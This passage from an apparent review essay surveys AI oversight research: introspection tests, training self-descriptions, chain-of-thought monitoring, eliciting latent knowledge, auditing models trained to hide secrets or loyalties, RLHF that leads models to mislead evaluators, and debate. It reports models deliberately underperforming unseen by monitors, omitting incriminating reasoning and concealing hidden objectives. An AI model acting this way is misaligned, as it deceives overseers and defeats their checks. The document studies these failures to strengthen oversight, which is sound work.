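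*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model that detects an injection may only be noticing that something is odd. In Lindsey's trials, the model's internal state was unusual exactly when someone had tampered with it. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its internal state. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, even with explicit instructions to distinguish the prompt's influence from tampering. Claude might do better, but the researchers couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment on it because outsiders don't have the necessary access.

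They also re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal states. A simple statistical program given only the input words predicted the labels at least as well. In one experiment, they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones unrelated to the text's meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

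Singh and colleagues set a high standard for introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number gets too large. The rule could detect tampering reliably, but they wouldn't count it as introspection because nothing in it represents the system's own state as such. For many purposes, the rule would still be good enough for a developer. She needs to know how often the report is right and what else triggers it, and she can measure both without deciding what counts as introspection.

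*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access to a model's own processes is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. This is closer to the evidence than the claim in the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. That claim is too strong, given Lindsey's results and those of Binder and colleagues.

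### Training models to describe themselves

Ordinary training does little to make a model describe itself accurately. It teaches the model to give good answers both to questions about its behavior and to other requests, but nobody checks whether the two match. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had models describe how they handle a type of request and, in a separate context, respond to a request of that type. They rewarded the models when the description fit the response.

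The researchers' first experiment used imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. A model learned to produce realistic series of flips for each coin but often couldn't state the probability that its own flips followed. They measured the match with R², which is 1 if the stated probabilities equal the actual ones and 0 if they are no better than giving every coin the average. On ten coins left out of the new training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

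The second experiment concerned when Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, refuses requests. Before training, it stated that it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The researchers had another model, Gemini, read Llama's stated rules and write requests that Llama should refuse if the rules were accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% afterwards, and it still answered 99% of the requests that its rules allowed. In a separate test on 400 borderline requests, the normalized gain from reading the rules rose from −9% to 81%.

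These figures come from training the model to change its descriptions. Pres and colleagues also kept the descriptions fixed and trained the behaviour to fit them. This made the model safer without making its account of itself more informative. Attempts to get harmful responses succeeded 0.5% of the time instead of 15%, though the model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Its rules now made predictions of its behaviour less accurate than having no rules at all, with a normalized gain of −29%. The researchers suggest that the rules were still vague, so Gemini interpreted them differently from the Llama model that had judged the training.

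Without precautions, models tended to adopt the rule "be safe" for every situation, which is so vague that it is consistent with almost anything they do. To discourage this, the researchers used several judges with different ethical outlooks, who would agree on how to apply a precise rule but not a vague one. The training data also have to include both requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused so few requests that there was almost nothing to test its rules against. Pres and colleagues did not test inputs designed to cause trouble, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour, which is often what developers most need to know about.

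A trained self-description might also go out of date when developers change the model, but *Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides some evidence that it can stay accurate. Models learned to predict their own behaviour from a fixed set of examples. As their behaviour drifted from those examples, their self-descriptions followed it, although nobody had trained them on the change.

OpenAI has tried a different approach, which it calls "confessions". According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the company trained models to write a confession after the main answer, and rewarded honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task. This reduced the penalty for admitting a fault. In tests, the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour. But a model that confessed to everything would miss nothing, so developers also need to know how often a model confesses to things it didn't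 do.

The same paper describes another method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, though they had never been trained to do so. This is encouraging because developers can't write training examples for faults they don't know about.

### Written reasoning as evidence

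Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. For developers, these steps have an advantage over an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use them to reach its answer, which makes them more likely to be part of its cause. Developers also use monitors, usually other AI models, to search this reasoning for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers and others called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

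OpenAI's tests have since shown some of that fragility. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed without the monitors detecting this.

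These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do under pressure more than what it usually does. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning.

The loss still makes a clean record weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks, that its reasoning reveals 90% of these cases, and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a task with nothing suspicious in its reasoning has about a 1% chance of involving misbehaviour. If the reasoning reveals only half of the cases, that chance rises to about 5%, though an admission in the reasoning is still as strong evidence of misbehaviour as before.

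The developer also has to know how often reasoning reveals misbehaviour, and that rate may differ between the test and real use. Mayne and colleagues obtained similar results when they gave observers the models' written reasoning instead of explanations meant for users. But the models in their experiments had no clear reason to hide anything, and the researchers leave open whether such explanations stay informative when a model has something to conceal.

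Future designs may put less of a model's reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. Looped Transformers pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. The experts mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says it wants to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring, but it also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on what the model writes.

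## Can people come to know what a model knows and they do not?

A patient can check a chatbot's claim about two drugs in a reference work, but if a model has worked out something that nobody else knows, no reference work will contain it. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses or represents internally but may not state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how people could train a model to report this knowledge.

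### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system looks for actions whose videos they would rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with someone tampering with the camera, would look as good to them as one that keeps the diamond safe.

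To forecast that a tampered camera will still show a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So people could avoid the bad plan if they could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get a true answer. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that cameras would defeat every sophisticated plan, and they don't want people to depend on outwitting their own security system.

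The developers could add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. They would train it on simple situations in which people know what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's own information into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they would reply:

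| What happens | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the third situation, which people can't label correctly because it fools them. If people include examples of it by mistake, the training favours the wrong reporter. For example, if ten of 1,000 training videos fooled their labellers, the human simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990.

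Even an honest reporter would have to translate the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The predictor may only record what is at each point in space, with nothing that corresponds to "the diamond is in the vault". Translation is easy in this case, since a program could search the points inside the vault for a diamond. It could be much harder if the model divides up the world in ways that people never have. Christiano and colleagues consider this a central part of the problem. In 2021 they were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards solving the problem, or at least towards a clear sense of why it is hard.

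### What training on answers can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. A system with poor information can therefore give honest answers that are wrong. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that if a system is sufficiently capable and has enough information, its honest answers are also the truthful ones, so rewarding truthful answers seems a promising way to get honest ones.

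One of their examples shows how this can fail. A model learns to label computer code as correct or faulty, and an engineer grades its labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the model could get full marks by learning to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two predictions differ only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

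Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference between models that perform equally well may produce the second kind of model. If the engineer does make mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, every model that always earns the highest possible reward will copy the engineer's judgements.

The paper's title is stronger than its main result. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that training will fail or how likely failure is. It also doesn't rule out methods that choose between equally successful models on other grounds, such as how they work internally. Christiano and colleagues had already looked for ways to favour the direct translator, but found a counterexample to each. The proof makes the task easier by assuming that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, which sets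 the translation problem aside.

Two proposals from 2026 aim to avoid this difficulty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal one. The model could learn how the rewarded answer changes as evaluators become harder to fool. But nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model would have to extrapolate. An honest extrapolation may not be the only one that fits its training.

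*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes using different wording to ask whether something is true and to ask what a person would say. This is meant to address the confusion between a reporter that states what the model believes and one that states what a person would say. The paper concedes that the system's internal representations could still contain beliefs that the system cannot express as statements.

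### A stronger standard

An honest reporter answers only the questions that people ask. Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* proposes a more demanding standard, ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer should know whatever we could reasonably say the system knows. No unaided person could meet this standard for a powerful system, so Christiano has in mind people with a great deal of AI help, such as a judge who listens to AI systems debate.

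We can interpret what a system knows in many ways. If a chess program makes a move and we assume it is trying to win, we may infer that it believes the resulting position favours Black. If another program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, we can say it knows the number is prime. This test resembles asking what the user on warfarin would have believed if her drugs had been harmless. The overseer has to know at least as much as the system does under every such interpretation.

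The word "reasonably" is hard to define. We could equally assume that the chess program is trying to look like a human player, and credit it with beliefs about people. With enough ingenuity, someone could find the solution to a chess problem in almost any pattern of numbers, but she would have solved the problem herself. Christiano's informal rule is that the hard work must not be left to the interpreter. That doesn't settle every case. If a program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, it is unclear whether the program knows what Alice thinks of Bob. The information may be there, but extracting it could take an enormous amount of work. *Nuances with ascription universality* also focuses on which ways of ascribing beliefs should count.

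It is also hard to say what makes an overseer better informed. Christiano doesn't require the overseer to be more accurate about everything, because even true information can move a belief the wrong way. Someone who learns that the street is wet becomes more confident that it rained, even if a cleaning truck has just gone by. Christiano would compare what the two parties know, but admits to having no idea how to define knowledge, and so relies on trust instead. The overseer counts as better informed if we would always side with it after learning what both believe. In symbols, for any quantity *X* and any simple information Φ about the two sets of beliefs:

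*E*[*X* | Φ] = *E*[*E*ₒ[*X*] | Φ]

Here *E* is our own expectation and *E*ₒ is the overseer's. If we learn that the overseer's estimate of the chance of a fault is 80% and the system's is 30%, our own estimate should be about 80%.

The standard therefore depends on who applies it. A debate judged by Alice can meet it from Christiano's point of view only if he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. A company's engineers could be satisfied with an overseer that their users have good reason to doubt. Christiano accepts that trusting the overseer is not as good as knowing that it will succeed, but he thinks trust is enough to answer the original reason for worry. Relying on trust is still a weakness for anyone who wants to know whether people have gained knowledge, because people can be confident in a badly informed overseer.

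### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became far better than any person, but it can't explain its moves in words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people didn't have and teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with others it had searched but not chosen. They recorded the numbers the network computed internally at each step and looked for a weighted sum of them that was consistently higher, or consistently lower, along the chosen line than along the others. A higher sum might reflect something AlphaZero plays toward, and a lower one something it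 plays to avoid. Each set of weights was a candidate concept. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions in which a late version of AlphaZero and a somewhat weaker one chose different best moves.

Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it. They trained this "student" on some of those positions, tested it on new ones, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second stage removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both stages.

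The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it. The paper reports percentages, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Puzzles solved |
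|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, and then brought it back. About ten plies later, that small weakness could make it worth giving up the queen. Before studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept. Afterwards, the grandmaster solved two of four new ones. On a different concept, valuing space above material, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying but missed its move in a later one.

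All four players improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, and one of them solved just one more. The grandmasters had no control group, so they may have improved because the new puzzles were easier or because they had learned that the answer was usually a surprising move. The experiment with AI students did include a comparison that could detect such general learning. A second group of grandmasters who studied random moves by AlphaZero would have shown whether the concepts themselves helped.

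The score could also understate what the players learned, because their comments on the later puzzles often mentioned AlphaZero's move before they chose another. But a player who predicts AlphaZero's move without seeing the reason for it has learned more about AlphaZero than about chess. The players' comments suggest they understood at least some of the plans.

Chess is a favourable case for this kind of teaching because the grandmasters already had nearly all the concepts they needed and could test an unfamiliar plan by playing it out. AlphaZero had also been trained to win games rather than to produce explanations that people would approve of. The owner of the diamond has no similar way to test the vault reporter's statements.

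### A model that adapts its teaching

Each grandmaster learned by studying the program's calculations, which were the same no matter what the player had misunderstood. A human coach would have asked why the player preferred a different move and chosen the next puzzle based on the answer. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a language model should teach people about itself the way such a coach would.

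In agentic interpretability, a model helps a person understand it over a long conversation. It tracks what the person knows and where she is confused, and uses this to choose what to explain next, without waiting for her to ask. She in turn develops an understanding of how the model works. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internal computation. In one of their imagined examples, a chess model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a new concept in small steps, with puzzles designed for that player. A model could also teach people a new word for a concept that has no human name, which might help when its concepts don't match theirs.

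Kim and colleagues don't think anyone can measure a person's picture of the model directly, so they suggest testing what she can do with it. If she has learned one of the model's concepts, such as what counts as a good answer, she should be able to predict how the model will rate new answers. This is the same idea as the simulatability test. If nobody can look up the right answers, researchers could measure a practical result, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

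A developer may instead want to use what she learns to improve the model. Suppose the model tells her that it understands a program poorly and should have the documentation. She can supply the documentation and see whether the model's work improves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this test measures only improvement in the model. The developer could follow the suggestion successfully and understand the model no better than before.

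Experiments would be difficult to repeat because each person's replies would shape the teaching differently. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development. That would save money, but language models can gain more from an explanation than people do, so the final test needs human learners.

The proposal depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and recommend inspective methods where safety is at stake. A deeper problem is that a detailed picture of what someone understands is also what a human simulator needs. A model that knows which faults a developer can't recognise could adapt its explanations to avoid mentioning them. Prediction tests would expose a model that generally taught her badly, but not one that described itself accurately except in a few situations the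 tests left out.

Even a cooperative model may be a poor teacher, because models often don't know why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to fluent speakers who can't state the rules of their grammar. They also suggest that researchers could question a model while changing its internal computation, and compare its explanations with the changes they made. This would make it harder for a deceptive model to keep its story consistent. The idea is reasonable, but the paper proposes it without testing it.

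### Drawing out withheld facts

Other researchers have trained models to conceal something and then tested methods of uncovering it. Because they know what is hidden, they can tell whether a method works. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes an early set of such models, which made systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Using probes, which are simple statistical programs that read an answer from a model's internal numbers, the researchers could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

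This shows that a model can represent the truth internally while stating something false. But a probe also has to learn from examples, and people can supply reliable ones only for questions they can answer. In the vault example, a probe might learn to detect what a person would believe, just as the reporter might.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed an encoded instruction, and the third gave advice suited to the user's gender. The researchers confirmed that the models used their secrets, then tested whether various techniques helped a smaller language model, the auditor, guess them.

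With the best techniques, the auditor identified the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. Most techniques failed when the auditor asked directly about the secret word. The most successful techniques used only the model's input and output text. Techniques that examined the model's internal state also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so there may be no trace of the secret to find at that moment.

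The way these test models are trained can also make a technique look better than it is. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model on narrow sets of examples, which left unusually clear traces of the secret in the models' internal states. When they mixed unrelated conversations into the training data, the techniques that use those states became less effective.

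The researchers also gave the auditor an important advantage by telling it what type of secret to look for. When the secret was the user's gender, the auditor had only two options, so a random guess would be right half the time. A real overseer may not know that there is a secret at all. But the auditor was a small model that guessed from a single exchange, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person might have found the secrets through ordinary conversation.

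Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose developers, for their own reasons, had trained them to withhold facts. Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, often gives false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but it sometimes answers correctly, which shows that it has the information. The researchers tested two of these models on 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts. Several techniques, including further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, made the answers more truthful. The strongest techniques also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, but no technique removed all the falsehoods.

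When the researchers asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. An overseer might therefore learn more from a model by asking it to check an answer than by asking the original question again. This may not work for a model that has also learned to defend its false answers.

People had written about all of these facts before the models learned them. The researchers took their list of true facts from another language model and had a third one check it, which they could do only because the information was already widely available. The models had also learned the facts in human language, so the facts didn't need to be translated. These experiments are good evidence about concealment, but they can't show that the same techniques would reveal something no person has ever known.

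*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a method that might eventually help with the translation: training a language model to answer questions about another model's internal state. The trained model retrieved hidden information from the models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. But its answers are also statements by a model, and people can confirm their reliability only when they already know the secret.

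How well an auditing method performs in tests also depends on how the test models were trained to hide their behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it did not admit to when asked. Behaviours that the models had learned from artificial documents were easier to uncover than those learned by imitating examples. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviours harder still to uncover. A developer who tested a method only on the easier models would overestimate how well it would work on a model whose hidden behaviours she had not put there herself.

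## Does a model's argument bring its evaluator closer to the truth?

An evaluator who can't check an answer has to judge it largely by the model's argument for it. A reviewer with ten minutes to check a long program can read the model's explanation and try a few inputs, but can't work through every case. The argument helps her only if the model argues more convincingly for right answers than for wrong ones.

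The evaluator's mistakes can also change the model, since training on human ratings reinforces whatever convinces the raters. Developers call this training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses a second model, called the reward model, which learns to predict the ratings.

### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reading task, each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. The 35 evaluators saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide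 whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs.

The researchers used two reward models for reading. One had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how many wrong answers the evaluators accepted:

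| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 |
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong answers in both cases. The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first setting, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

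Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result. In one case, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find. In the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more relevant and its arguments were less often self-contradictory.

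Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers only. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the harm. Evaluators in the reading task were under unusual time pressure, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the results apply best to people who have the evidence but not enough time to use it.

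### What the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

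The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. In those cases, the model could do little but guess and invent support for its guess. When they repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

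They then repaired the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the new model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%, so the size of the improvement is a little uncertain, though accuracy rose in both sets of figures.

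Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing information. One of their own runs contradicts this. When they shortened the stories again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The new model or prompts must therefore have been enough to remove it, even without the full story. The original result still looks fragile, because this was a fairly small change.

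The repaired run doesn't test the main claim about people. It covered only one of the three settings, which wasn't the one that produced the 24.1-point increase, and nobody asked people to judge the new model's answers. A model with 72% accuracy still gives 28 wrong answers in every 100, and evaluators might accept more of those 28 than they would have before training. Chandna and colleagues reply that a model would probably have to learn to fool its reward model before it could fool people. This is plausible, but average accuracy doesn't measure how convincing the remaining errors are.

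The original team defended the missing information as part of the design. They argued that real evaluators can't check a long text for every answer, and that judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the full stories either. They had not told the model to deceive anyone or deliberately rewarded deception, and they said that other developers also shorten texts during training. Chandna and colleagues reply that the earlier judges had other help, such as software that verified quotations, and that the original paper described its method as standard without mentioning these choices. The original paper does leave the story out when it lists the reward model's inputs. But readers could easily have missed the problem, because the paper also leaves the story out of the inputs for the model being trained, which did receive part of it.

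The defence is convincing about the researchers' intentions but not about realism. If a company found that its reward model had no access to the documents it was meant to judge, it would presumably fix the error.

The human data still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. In the reading task, this happened after training in which the reward model couldn't check the answers and the model being trained usually couldn't find them. That result doesn't show whether properly built RLHF has the same effect, or how large the effect would be. The criticism weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. The training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and evaluators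 then relied on simple tests. Both teams accept that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead.

### Two models and a judge

A person who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when someone else points it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. In their proposal, called debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and each tries to convince the judge. Making a false claim is risky because the opponent gains by exposing it. They hoped this would make telling the truth the best way to win, so that the judge could choose correctly without knowing everything the models know.

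Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as this judge. Outside experiments, however, the model normally chooses which answer to argue for.

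In the first experiments, short debates between people did not significantly help judges with hard reading questions, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). A later experiment found that debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Over three rounds, they wrote arguments and quoted the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers limited both debates and consultancies to 900 words, so that judges in debates would not have more to read than judges in consultancies.

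| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people who could read the stories answered 89% of such questions correctly, though that study included some less clear-cut questions. Debate therefore brought human judges close to the accuracy of people with the full text.

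Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. With model judges, this raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies, where the model has no opponent. Selection helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer, but it helped debaters more when they argued for the right one, apparently because an opponent could challenge misleading arguments.

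Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate works beyond this kind of reading task. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and equally strong or weaker models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all nine. But it clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. When judges had the same information as the debaters but were less capable, debate gave them little or no advantage. Debate also never beat giving the judge the article.

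Debate's advantage over the single adviser is less impressive than it sounds, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its answer, as a chatbot normally would. Judges were as likely to accept its choice when it was wrong as when it was right. In the corresponding debates, judges did slightly worse than with the adviser when the first debater had chosen correctly, but much better when it had chosen wrongly.

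Every judge in that study was a model. Kenton and colleagues suggest that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly but gives them little practice in judging debates. People might benefit more from debates, or models might get better at judging them with training.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject many people already have opinions about, using 121 claims about Covid-19. The participants were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. They first judged a claim true or false, then questioned either two debating copies of GPT-4o or a single GPT-4o adviser, and judged the claim again. The researchers gave the models sources to cite.

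| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise the final scores, which favour debate by about 10 points overall. Part of this difference existed before the judges had any help. Relative to the judges' starting scores, debate's advantage is about 8 points overall and only 2 for the sceptical judges.

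In the overall result for the single adviser, two large effects nearly cancel out. Combining the paper's figures shows that judges' accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth, and fell from about 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. The adviser strongly influenced the judges, who could only partly tell when it was wrong.

The result therefore depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half the time. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, about 79% of their final answers would be correct, more than after debate. Judges would do better with the single adviser than with debate once it was right about 70% of the time. A user with a generally accurate chatbot might do better to listen to it than to judge a debate, but she could still be misled whenever it was wrong.

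When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. This may be because people who trust scientific authority are also more receptive to an adviser that cites studies, but the experiment didn't test this.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than judges did with a single adviser and only slightly worse than they did after debate. These scores are approximate, because the scale let judges report less than 50% confidence in the answer they had chosen, and some may not have treated their rating as a probability.

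Knowing something about a subject seems to offer some protection from a single adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones if people had low confidence. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that, after hearing a single adviser, 40.7% of judges who were initially correct but had low confidence changed to the wrong answer, compared with 26.7% of those with high confidence. But confidence also makes people harder to correct when they are wrong, and in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

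Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges, who were right 70.1% of the time, with GPT-4o. It was right 69.8% of the time after debate, and 78.5% when it role-played a participant and the debaters knew that participant's profile. However, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge in only about two-thirds of debates, whether or not it role-played a participant. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree 58% of the time. A model can therefore match people's average accuracy while making different mistakes, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what would fool a person.

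### Facts or refutation?

In a debate, the judge sees the case for each answer and each debater's attacks on the other's case. Either could make her more accurate. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the judge hadn't read the story, so she learned something about it from every genuine quotation. Her accuracy could have risen well above 60% even if neither debater had exposed an error by the other.

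Kenton and colleagues' results raise the same suspicion, since debate clearly helped only the judges who were missing information. If debate mainly delivers facts, it will help less when the judge has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. For example, a reviewer who has a program's complete code still needs someone to show her the fault.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a control called double consultancy to separate the two effects. A model writes a case for each answer without seeing the opposing case, and the judge reads both together. She receives arguments for both sides, but no rebuttals. Any further improvement from a real debate measures the value of refutation. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

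| What the judge sees | Correct |
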